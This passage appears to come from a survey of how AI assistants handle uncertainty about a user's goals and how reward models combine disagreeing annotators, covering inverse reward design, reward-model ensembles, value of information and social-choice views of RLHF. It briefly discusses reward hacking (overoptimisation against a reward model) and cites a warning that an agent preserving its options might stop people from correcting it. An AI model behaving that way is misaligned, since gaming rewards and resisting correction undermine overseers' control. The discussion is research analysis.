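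*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIPS, an assistant that draws on people's actions as well as their words. In one puzzle, a player asks for the red key when there are several. CLIPS assumes she has a plan for both of them and is mentioning only part of it, so it uses her actions so far to infer which key she means. If several goals remain possible, it takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

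This means maximising the average utility. An assistant could instead maximise the average minus a multiple of the variance, or the worst-case utility. If the goals are equally likely, the plans score as follows.

| Plan | Average | Variance | Average minus 0.1 × variance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 5 | 16 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Reversed | 5 | 16 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Compromise | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

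The variance rule selects Compromise whenever the multiplier is above about 0.03. But if evidence raises the probability of goal B to 75 per cent, Reversed has an average of 7 and a variance of 12, so it scores 5.8 and beats Compromise. The worst-case rule does not use the probabilities, so it would still select Compromise.

### Inverse Reward Design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) contains an influential early use of the worst-case rule. In its example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function that gives a robot points for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so she doesn't think about lava. If the robot later meets lava and follows her reward function literally, it may drive straight in.

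Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward function as evidence of what Alice wants. They assume that she is more likely to write a particular function if it leads to behaviour she would like in the environment she has in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the resulting behaviour in training)

The number β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Since the training map has no lava, a true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it explain Alice's choice equally well. The robot therefore becomes fairly sure how she feels about grass but remains unsure about lava.

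If the robot maximised the average of the possible rewards, it would act as though that average were certainly correct and ignore their spread. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of possible true rewards and chose the route that did best under the worst of them. They could find the worst reward for a whole route or separately for each step. The step-by-step method is more cautious, since a different reward can be the worst at each step. It also worked better, because with whole routes a single sampled reward had to assign low values to every kind of terrain at once.

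They tested the method on a grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings for some cells, and the robot went to a target that both sensors identified. A harder version described each cell by 50 numbers, none of which stood for lava. The robot still did well if Alice's reward depended directly on those numbers. It did much worse if a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

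The worst case also depends on where zero is set for each possible reward. Comparisons with behaviour in training show which route Alice would prefer, but not how good any route is in absolute terms. The same problem arises with the itineraries if the assistant knows only how much better or worse each plan is than some reference plan. The next table gives each plan's lowest score when the reference plan scores 0 under both goals.

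| Reference plan | One-sided | Compromise | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | −3.5 | 0 | −3.5 |
| One-sided | 0 | −4.5 | −8 |
| Reversed | −8 | −4.5 | 0 |

The reference plan always wins, because another plan could beat it only by being better under both goals. The variance penalty has the same weakness, since the reference plan always has a variance of zero. By contrast, One-sided's average is half a point above Compromise's whichever plan is the reference.

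Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. If the robot's starting position counts as 0, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. If typical behaviour in training counts as 0, it tries to do what it would have done in training. The third reference point adjusts for the total reward available on the map. Typical training behaviour worked best. They attributed this to the similarity between the training and test maps, and expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

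A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore thought the robot should use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. Liampas (2023) did this in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* by having a person repeatedly choose which of several reward functions produced the best behaviour in new environments. While it was learning, the robot planned with either a step-by-step minimum or a variance penalty. In this version, the robot's caution is mostly temporary and fades as the person's answers narrow down the true reward.

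### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models face a similar problem with reward models, which can fit human comparisons well and still give some bad answers high scores. Many have used an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same answers. If the models learn from the same comparisons and differ only in their random starting points, each is a separate guess about one standard. (Disagreement between the annotators themselves is a different matter.)

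Uncertain high scores are probably overestimates, so there is good reason to mark them down even if fairness is not a concern. Suppose 100 itineraries are all worth exactly 5, and the assistant's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 7.5 on average, but the chosen itinerary is still worth 5. Searching more itineraries widens the gap. The same thing happens when training pushes a language model towards whatever its reward model overrates, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. Liu and colleagues describe it as decision-making under a misspecified model.

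Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the average, the minimum and a variance penalty on ensembles of five reward models. A larger "gold" reward model took the place of human judges, and in some tests the researchers reversed a quarter of its comparisons to imitate human disagreement. When a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers and returned the highest-scoring one, the minimum and the variance penalty did not lead to overoptimisation, but the average did when some comparisons were reversed. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty also needed a small penalty for drifting away from the original model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times larger to prevent overoptimisation, and performance suffered.

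Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They pointed out that the minimum is meaningless if each reward model has its own arbitrary zero. If one model scores two answers at 2 and 1 and another scores them at 12 and 11, the minimum always comes from the first model. They therefore trained the models to keep the sum of the scores in each comparison close to zero. Even so, the minimum did worse than the average, the median and the average minus the standard deviation.

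All of these rules fail when the models make the same mistake. In one case, every model in the ensemble gave a high score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question. Systems trained against an ensemble still overused stock formats or wrote summaries that were too long or too short. Ensembles did better when each member had its own pretraining run, the expensive first stage of training, but this didn't eliminate the problem.

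Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how the rules are related. They imagine an adversary who can make low rewards more probable but pays a price for doing so. If r is the uncertain reward and b sets the price, the resulting score is

−b log E[e^(−r/b)]

When b is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing, so the score is close to the average. As b approaches 0, the score approaches the minimum. If r has a normal distribution, the score is exactly the average minus the variance divided by 2b. For any fixed b, the formula ranks options the same way as the average of −e^(−r/b), a concave transform of the reward.

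One-sided shows how the variance formula can fail. With b = 10, the full formula gives 4.22 and the variance formula gives 4.2. With b = 1, the full formula gives 1.69 but the variance formula gives −3, although the worst possible result is 1. The variance formula fails because two equally likely values, 9 and 1, are far from a normal distribution. Hahami and colleagues found the same failure in an ensemble where eight models rated an answer highly and two did not. They still recommend the variance formula as a default for small ensembles, which contain too little information to estimate the shape of the distribution.

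Newer methods are designed to avoid running several reward models. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) studies how to add a measure of uncertainty to a single trained model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a small network to predict some of the reward model's internal features, and uses the network's prediction errors to penalise unfamiliar answers.

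Newer methods still use reference points. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a penalty based on how far an answer is from the average answer before reinforcement learning. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) keeps the minimum over an ensemble but first sets the average reward in the training data to zero for each prompt. Both choices resemble the training reference that worked best in Lavaland. But staying close to familiar behaviour isn't always safe. According to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), more conservative training on a fixed dataset can make reward hacking worse when the model later keeps learning from new answers.

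### Why a goal has no claim to a fair chance

A planner who cares about fairness between A and B might toss a coin between One-sided and Reversed. An assistant that applies an ex ante square-root rule to the traveller's two possible goals would do the same, since the toss gives each goal an expected utility of 5. The toss also scores 5 under the worst-case and variance rules, higher than Compromise, if the assistant averages over the coin's two outcomes before comparing the goals.

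The traveller gains nothing from a coin toss. If her two possible goals are equally likely, she has an even chance of 9 or 1 whether the assistant tosses a coin or just picks the museum plan. The toss gives both goals the same chance, but she has only one of them. When A and B are neighbours, the toss gives B a chance that B would otherwise lack.

The toss can even harm her. Suppose the assistant is 80 per cent sure that she has goal A. One-sided is then worth 7.4 on average. Garrabrant's rule, which averages the logarithms of expected utilities, would have the assistant choose One-sided with a probability of seven eighths and Reversed with one eighth. Goals A and B would then have expected utilities of 8 and 2, in proportion to their probabilities, but the traveller's average would fall to 6.8. She would lose 0.6 of a point because the rule raises the expected utility of a goal she probably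 doesn't have.

She may enjoy both museums and restaurants. This third possible goal needs its own column, where Compromise might be worth 9. The assistant would then choose Compromise because it suits her, without having to bargain between her other possible goals.

### Keeping options open

Using the plain average already leads to caution when a mistake would be disastrous, as it did for the doctor with three drugs. It can also lead to caution about irreversible steps, provided the assistant expects to learn more.

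Suppose the assistant has to book today, and the traveller may tell it her goal tomorrow. A non-refundable museum pass commits the assistant to One-sided, which gives her an average of 5 points. A refundable pass lowers her score by one point but lets the assistant switch plans. With the refundable pass, she gets 8 points whichever goal she has if she tells the assistant, and an average of 4 if she doesn't. The assistant should buy the refundable pass if there is more than a 25 per cent chance that she will tell it.

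Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) prove a general version of this in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. In their model, an agent doesn't know its true goal until a person reveals it later. The best policy balances the average reward the agent collects in the meantime against its ability to pursue the possible goals afterwards. The agent therefore has a reason not to push a crate irretrievably into a corner, even if its present instructions don't mention the crate.

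This kind of caution disappears if the agent expects no correction, since it then does best by maximising the average reward. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent trying to keep its own options open might stop people from correcting it, or go somewhere they can't easily reach it. The traveller benefits from being able to change plans, which isn't always the same as the assistant being able to pursue many goals.

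### What one question is worth

The assistant could simply ask whether she prefers museums or restaurants. Without an answer, the best it can do is 5 on average. With a truthful answer, it can choose One-sided or Reversed accordingly and give her 9 either way. The question is therefore worth 4 points, and the assistant should ask if answering would cost her less than that. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the general formula:

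value of a question = average over possible answers of the best expected utility after each answer − best expected utility now

If the assistant is 95 per cent sure of goal A, One-sided is worth 8.6 and asking the question is worth only 0.4. If the odds are even but the traveller's answer has a 20 per cent chance of misleading the assistant, asking is worth 2.4. Asking which of two equally good trains to book would be worth nothing, however unsure the assistant was of the answer.

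Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities and choose questions in this way. In one test, the model had to guess an animal, worth 1 point, or diagnose a disease, worth 10, so the disease justified more questions. Across four kinds of task and several penalties for asking, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons.

Sometimes it is better to act first and let the user correct the result. Suppose answering a question and correcting a draft itinerary each lower the traveller's score by 1 point. Asking first gives her 8 points. If the assistant instead sends One-sided as a draft, she needs to correct it only half the time, so she gets 8.5 on average. This works for a draft but not for tickets the assistant has already bought.

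*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that takes later corrections into account. In a simulated household, it had to cook meals for users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, it satisfied 56 per cent of new users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering task, it was the only system tested that asked for less help overall when users could correct its answers. Language models played the users, so the effect of annoying a real person is still uncertain.

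More reasoning did not produce the same behaviour. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini, the model asked for very few clarifications, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. The model seems to have used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the question as it already understood it.

### The user's own attitude to risk

Even if the assistant knows her goal, the traveller still faces ordinary risks, such as rain or a full restaurant. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) give the example of Nate and Kate, who both like a new restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one that takes bookings. Each has an even chance of getting a table at the new one. Nate takes the chance and Kate books the dull one. An assistant that knew only how much they liked each restaurant could not tell which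 option to choose for either of them.

This attitude belongs inside each column. The vNM utilities already include it, so the assistant should average over the weather without adding caution of its own. If the assistant took square roots of the final results, it could refuse her a gamble she wants, such as an outdoor exhibition worth 9 in sunshine and 1 in rain, even if it had no doubt about her goal.

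Her attitude to risk also applies to the risk that the assistant misunderstands her. If the assistant guesses her goal by tossing a coin, she faces even odds of 9 or 1 on her own scale, whichever goal she has. With vNM utilities, she values this gamble at 5 and prefers it to Compromise. If she instead follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², she values it at 3 and prefers Compromise. So a designer needs a reason to make the assistant more cautious than she is, such as evidence that its probabilities are unreliable or that its search favours plans it has overrated. Better information can remove these doubts about the table without changing her attitude to risk.

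Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish three views of which attitude to risk an assistant should use. On the deferential view, it adopts the user's. On the permissive view, it may use any reasonable attitude. On the required view, some outside standard determines the right one, as in Buchak's Risk Principle for choosing on a stranger's behalf. Deference seems right for an assistant that represents someone, for instance by writing her emails. It seems less suitable for a self-driving car whose owner likes to speed, since other people share the road.

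The answer may also depend on whether people care about risk for its own sake. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. If the client was cautious only to make sure she had enough money, she has lost nothing she values. But if she also values not having her savings put at risk, the adviser has failed her despite the profit.

The underlying difficulty is that it is often unclear on whose behalf an artificial agent is deciding, which Thoma (2022) calls the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. A designer whose assistant plans a million holidays can expect good and bad guesses to average out, but each traveller has only one holiday. The designer's comfort with the overall result is therefore a poor substitute for each traveller's own attitude to risk.

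Current models have risk attitudes of their own. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context. Many of the newest models simply compared average payoffs, whatever the payoffs were. This can be too risky when the payoffs are money. An assistant that compares average dollars would turn down a sure $40,000 for even odds of $81,000 or $1,000, though a user with the square-root utility from the earlier income example would prefer any sure amount above $25,000 to that gamble.

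## How reward models combine annotators who disagree

A traveller can tell an assistant which of two goals is hers, but several annotators asked which of two answers is better may sincerely disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed on 39 per cent of the pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. In a sample of these cases, most disagreements came from matters of taste, such as length and formatting, or from ambiguous questions. Errors in the answers played a part in 14 per cent of the sampled cases from one dataset and 24 per cent from the other.

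Some replies may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes choose without any underlying preference, and that researchers have no tools yet for telling these replies from the rest. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

The usual procedure ignores these differences. It pools all the comparisons without recording who made them and fits one score to each answer using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores.

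### From win rates to Borda count

Training adjusts the scores until they predict the comparisons as well as possible. If an answer wins more often than its score predicts, a higher score fits the data better, and if it wins less often, a lower one does. The adjustments stop when the predicted and actual shares of wins are equal for every answer:

average over z of 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = share of comparisons that y wins

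Here r(y) is the score of answer y, and z is an answer drawn at random from the pool. The left side rises with r(y), so an answer that wins a larger share of its comparisons always gets a higher score. In voting theory this share is called the answer's Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model still ranks answers by Borda count when annotators differ in ways that the model's inputs don't record. Their proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each answer any score.

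The main example is a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else. Suppose they make up 80 per cent of users, and the utilities are as follows.

| Answer | High-income (80%) | Low-income (20%) | Average | Average of square roots | Lowest | Comparisons won |
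|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant information | 4 | 9 | 5 | 2.20 | 4 | 20% |
| Other advice | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 1.99 | 1 | 80% |

Harsanyi's sum, the square-root rule and maximin all favour the grant information. But if students always choose the answer they prefer, the reward model scores the other advice 1.39 points higher, which corresponds to being chosen in 80 per cent of comparisons. The scores would be the same if the grant information were worth 900 to low-income students, because a comparison records only which answer a student prefers, not how strongly.

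How much this matters depends on the next stage of training. Halpern and colleagues give the standard formula, in which the trained system's chance of giving an answer is proportional to its original chance multiplied by e^(βr). Here r is the answer's score, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the two answers start out equally likely, the chatbot gives the grant information one time in five when β is 1 and one time in 1,025 when β is 5.

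Borda count also fits the general formula for combining utilities, in which a function f transforms each utility before averaging. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that f is then each annotator's own percentile scale, the share of all answers that the annotator likes less. Suppose an annotator's utilities are normally distributed with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A fall in utility from 5 to 3 moves an answer from the 50th percentile to the 16th, but a fall from 3 to 1 moves it only from the 16th to the 2nd. Under the square root, the second fall counts for more. An inequality-averse rule gives most weight to changes at the bottom of the scale, where the percentile scale is almost flat.

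This has some advantages. Annotators' utilities have no agreed common unit, and the percentile scale gives everyone the same range, much as variance normalisation gives moral theories equal influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that it could be dangerous to cater to people with the most extreme preferences. They also prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the ranking agrees with the average whenever the differences between annotators are equally large and independent for every answer. The differences are not independent in the college example, because the students who value the grant information more than average are the same ones who value the other advice less.

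### Acceptable answers, near-copies and false reports

With two answers, the Borda winner is the one the majority prefers. With three, the Borda winner can lose to another answer by majority vote, as in an example from a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

| Answer | 60% of annotators | 30% | 10% | Average | Lowest | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 60% |
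| Y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 | 65% |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% |

The sum of utilities selects X, maximin selects Z and the reward model selects Y. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. Critics complain that the rule rewards blandness. Y wins because it beats Z so often. How badly anyone fares under X has no effect, so the choice of Y does not reflect inequality aversion, though it can look like it.

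The result also depends on which answers are in the pool. Without Z, X beats Y by 60 per cent to 40. If the pool contains three paraphrases of X instead of one, each of them wins 55 per cent of its comparisons and Y wins 52.5 per cent, so X comes first again. This problem arises in practice because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Many developers replace each set of votes with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. The reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule, and X comes first with two wins.

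Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If a quarter of the people who love X claim to prefer Z to Y, Y's share of wins drops to 57.5 per cent and X wins. By lying about a comparison that doesn't involve X, they get an answer worth 10 to them instead of 3.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), however, prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that nobody gains by lying to a certain kind of system trained on anonymous comparisons. The system repeatedly chooses between two options, in the same mix of cases as in training, and picks each with the probability that the fitted scores imply, rather than searching for the highest-scoring answer. Its effect on everyone's welfare is then the same as if a randomly drawn annotator made each choice. An annotator who lied about Y and Z would only make the system choose the one they like less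 more often. The proof assumes that utilities are linear in a fixed set of features and that annotators always choose what they prefer. The incentive to lie therefore depends on how the developer uses the scores, and it returns if training pushes hard towards the top-scoring answer.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss of total welfare from following a random annotator has no upper limit when a small group cares much more than everyone else. In real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, they found that the loss was limited because this pattern did not arise. However, they inferred how much people cared from the same kind of comparisons, which may miss a rare but urgent need such as the low-income students'. Some of the 2,387 annotators of chatbot answers fared worse under the standard method than if the system had chosen at random.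 The same was true when the system maximised the sum of utilities.

### Why comparisons hide the average

The running example shows how little anonymous comparisons reveal. Two equally large groups of annotators, A and B, compare the options One-sided (worth 9 to A and 1 to B), Reversed (1 to A and 9 to B) and Compromise (4.5 to each). Each option wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, so a reward model gives all three the same score. If Compromise were worth 8 to everybody, it would have by far the highest average, but annotators would make the same choices and the reward model would still score all three equally.

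Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general using just two answers. One answer is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, the other answer is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the rest, so its average is 1. In a second population, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. Annotators split evenly between the two answers in both populations. Any method that receives only these comparisons must rank the answers the same way in both, so it gets one population wrong no matter how many annotators are added.

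The proof assumes that people always choose the answer they prefer. Real annotators waver, and the Bradley–Terry model treats wavering as a sign that two answers are close in value. Choice frequencies then carry some information about the strength of preferences, but not enough if each person makes only one comparison. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70 per cent of users prefer an answer to the alternative by one point and the rest like it much less. If the rest prefer the alternative by five points, the answer is worse by 0.8 points on average but still wins 51.4 per cent of comparisons. It would win just as often if every user preferred it by 0.055 points. Making the minority's dislike a hundred times stronger lowers the answer's share of wins only to 51.2 per cent.

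Aouad and colleagues also work out how much influence each user has when the differences between answers follow a normal distribution. The standard method then learns a weighted average of users' preferences, and the weight depends on p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the user picks a given answer. This product is 0.25 for someone who is undecided and about 0.01 for someone who chooses the same way 99 per cent of the time. In their formula, the weight multiplies the preference itself and shrinks only in proportion as the preference grows, so users with very strong preferences all have about the same influence. This contradicts their statement that users with the strongest preferences end up with no influence.

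### The Sign Estimator

Aouad and colleagues want the reward model to rank answers by average utility, and they cite Harsanyi's 1955 theorem in support. They acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities describe definite answers, not lotteries. This gap matters because they measure utility by how consistently people choose, not by how they choose between lotteries. A person may choose the shorter answer every time without caring much about length.

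Their method, the Sign Estimator, changes only the loss, which training minimizes. The standard loss depends on the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice, so the size of the score difference matters. The new loss is the number of comparisons in which the model scores the rejected answer higher. For a single pair, minimizing it gives the higher score to the answer that the majority chose. With many answers, it produces the scores that contradict the fewest comparisons. X wins in the three-answer example, as it does under the average.

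The majority agrees with the average if users' utilities are spread symmetrically around it, so that for every user who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. Aouad and colleagues prove that their method recovers the average ranking under this assumption, and note that common economic models of varied tastes satisfy it.

Assuming symmetry is not enough to avoid the impossibility proof, because both populations in the proof are symmetric. The values 3 and −1 are equally far from their average of 1, and 1 and −3 are equally far from −1. The method also requires people to choose at random with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. In the first population, 95 per cent of the half who value the answer at 3 would then choose it, as would 27 per cent of the half who value it at −1. The answer would win 61 per cent of comparisons in the first population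 and 39 per cent in the second, so the majority choice would match the sign of the average in both.

When a population is not symmetric, the Sign Estimator can fail just as the standard method does. With the same wavering, grant information would win about 42 per cent of comparisons, so the estimator would rank it below the other advice. The estimator corrects other errors of the standard method, but it does not help a minority with an unusually strong need.

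Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, built from long interviews with real Americans. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each person was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs, and the researchers used these estimates to fit a set of preferences for each person. They then measured the angle between the learned preferences and the true average, where 0° means perfect agreement. The standard method was off by 63° and the Sign Estimator by 41°. The standard method ranked 12 per cent of pairs differently from the true average, compared with 8 per cent for the Sign Estimator. The simulated population did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the Sign Estimator seems to tolerate some departure from it. When the researchers multiplied the variance of people's preferences by 12, the error rates rose to 18 per cent for the standard method and 11 per cent for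 the Sign Estimator.

This test takes its true preferences from choice probabilities, so it cannot show whether those probabilities measure what matters to people. The new loss is also harder to minimise, so the researchers had to use a smooth approximation.

### Learning more from each annotator

Another remedy is to ask each person more than once. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study annotators who compare the same two answers several times. If someone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, we can calculate the difference in utility between the two answers from how often they choose each one. A person who picks an answer 9 times out of 10 prefers it by about ln(9), or 2.2 points.

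Short runs of choices give a biased estimate, and averaging over more people does not remove the bias. Someone who picks the same answer 10 times out of 10 seems to have an infinitely strong preference. If the researcher caps the estimate at the largest possible difference, it is too low on average. Aiyer and Shao prove that this simple method may need 100 times as many repeats to detect a gap in average utility that is 10 times smaller. One of their better methods replaces each logarithm with a sum of fractions. For 10 picks out of 10, it uses 1 + ½ + … + 1/10, or 2.93, and for 9 out of 10, it uses (1 + ½ + … + 1/9) − 1, or 1.83. The bias then shrinks so fast that detecting a gap 10 times smaller takes only a fixed number of extra repeats, and they prove that no method can do fundamentally better.

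Current data fall well short of this. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of chatbot answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. Asking the same person a question again may not help much either, because the theory treats each choice as independent, while people remember their last answer and tend to repeat it.

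Annotators could also rank three or more answers at once. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that such rankings are necessary to identify hidden types of annotator, because paired comparisons cannot do so. Suppose half the annotators put Compromise first, then One-sided and then Reversed, and the other half rank them in the opposite order. Every pair splits evenly, as it did when Compromise was everybody's second choice. Full rankings distinguish this population from the earlier one, but they don't show whether a second choice is nearly as good as the first or nearly as bad as the last.

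*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for asking annotators directly how much better one answer is, since Bradley–Terry scores predicted people's stated strength of preference poorly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that if annotators rate each answer on a shared scale, ordinary regression recovers the average. But then the developer has to assume that one person's 4 means the same as another's, and anyone who wants more influence can exaggerate.

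### Treating disagreement as risk

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed distributional preference learning, which represents disagreement instead of trying to recover the average. The reward model predicts a distribution of possible scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and the other divides the probability among ten evenly spaced scores. Both learn from ordinary comparisons by predicting how often a score drawn from one answer's distribution will be higher than a score drawn from the other's. The spread of these scores represents differences between annotators or between the standards they applied, so it should remain even with unlimited data, unlike disagreement within an ensemble, which comes from a lack of data.

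The researchers tested the idea on comparisons in which some labels recorded which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The reward model's input did not include which standard applied. In the original data, the model could have inferred the standard from the question, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. They then collected 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot.

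| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten scores, both, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, both, ranked by 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The 0.01 quantile is the score that an answer has a 1 per cent chance of falling below. Ranking by it instead of the average reduced the number of harmful answers that came out ahead from 60 to 25. The version with an average and a variance improved less, from 30.5 to 20.3 per cent. Both versions did worse than the ordinary model when they ranked by the average, so the improvement came from caution, not from more accurate predictions. The test compared only scores, and nobody trained a chatbot on them.

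Caution makes sense here because the conflict is between two standards, not two groups of people. An answer that is helpful by one standard and dangerous by the other is risky, and the developer has good reason to avoid the bad result. Giving less weight to the helpfulness standard is not unfair to anyone.

The same calculation has a different effect when the spread in scores comes from differences between people. If every group makes up more than 1 per cent of annotators, the 0.01 quantile is the score from whichever group likes the answer least. Ranking answers by that score amounts to applying maximin to each answer separately. In the college example this would help the low-income students, since the lowest utility is 4 with the grant information and 1 without it. But the group that likes an answer least can change from one answer to the next, and it may not be the group that fares worst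 overall.

Suppose two equally large groups, A and B, each ask two questions. The second has only one possible answer.

| Question | Answer | A | B | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | P | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| First | Q | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | Only answer | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The quantile selects Q because A would object to P more than anyone objects to Q. Over both questions, B then averages 2.5 and A averages 6.5. With P, B would average 5 and A would average 6. Choosing Q therefore gives the better-off group one more point on one question and the worse-off group five fewer. A developer who wants to protect B has to know which annotators belong together and add up their results across questions, as maximin training objectives do.

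### Whether the spread is real

Distributional models learn from the same comparisons as ordinary ones, so they have the same limits. In the running example, where every pair splits evenly, a model that gives all three options the same average score fits the data perfectly, whatever spread it gives each one. The comparisons don't show that One-sided divides people and Compromise does not, so ranking by a low quantile could put either one ahead of the other. Real data includes many similar answers in different pairings, which provides more evidence about spread, but only if the model's assumptions about the shape of the distributions are right.

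Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* for models that predict an average and a variance. Adding the same number to all the averages, or multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Rankings by quantile are also unaffected, since all the quantiles shift or stretch together. But a standard deviation of 2 has no fixed meaning, so a developer cannot use it to decide how much disagreement is too much.

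They solve this by adding two coarse labels for each answer, which record whether it scores above a low threshold and above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 3 and 7, and an answer has an 84 per cent chance of passing the first and a 16 per cent chance of passing the second. If its scores are normally distributed, the thresholds lie one standard deviation either side of the average, so the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. On four datasets with divided annotators, models trained with these labels predicted preferences better than the alternatives and produced better chatbots. The labels in these experiments came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so although they fix the scale, they aren't direct evidence of how far people differ.

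Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can be used to identify pairs of answers that divide people. An ordinary model gives each answer one score, so they treated a small difference between two scores as a sign of disagreement. They measured how often this method ranked a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair without such disagreement. Guessing would be right half the time. Ordinary Bradley–Terry models were right 44 to 49 per cent of the time, even when trained on every annotator's choice instead of the majority's. Two much larger public reward models were right 40 and 49 per cent of the time. These models often scored one answer well above the other when people were sharply divided.

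The version of distributional preference learning with an average and a variance scored 55 per cent at detecting disagreement on one dataset and 57 on the other. But it picked the answer that annotators preferred only 53 and 57 per cent of the time, compared with 65 to 68 per cent for the Bradley–Terry models. When Zhang and colleagues changed the training to also use ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences, detection rose to 62 and 58 per cent with no loss of accuracy. The best detector, at 65 per cent, was trained on individual ratings on a five-point scale. The methods that detected disagreement best therefore used more information from annotators than choices between two answers.

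## Training for the worst-off group, and when to take the average

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons combines everyone's preferences by a rule that its developer may never have chosen. Other methods fit a separate reward model for each group of annotators and make the weight given to each group explicit. The developer then has to choose a welfare function and decide whether to apply it before or after averaging over prompts and randomly sampled answers.

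### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, chose the minimum as their welfare function. They train a language model to maximise

(lowest value, over groups g, of E[r_g(x, y)]) − β × drift

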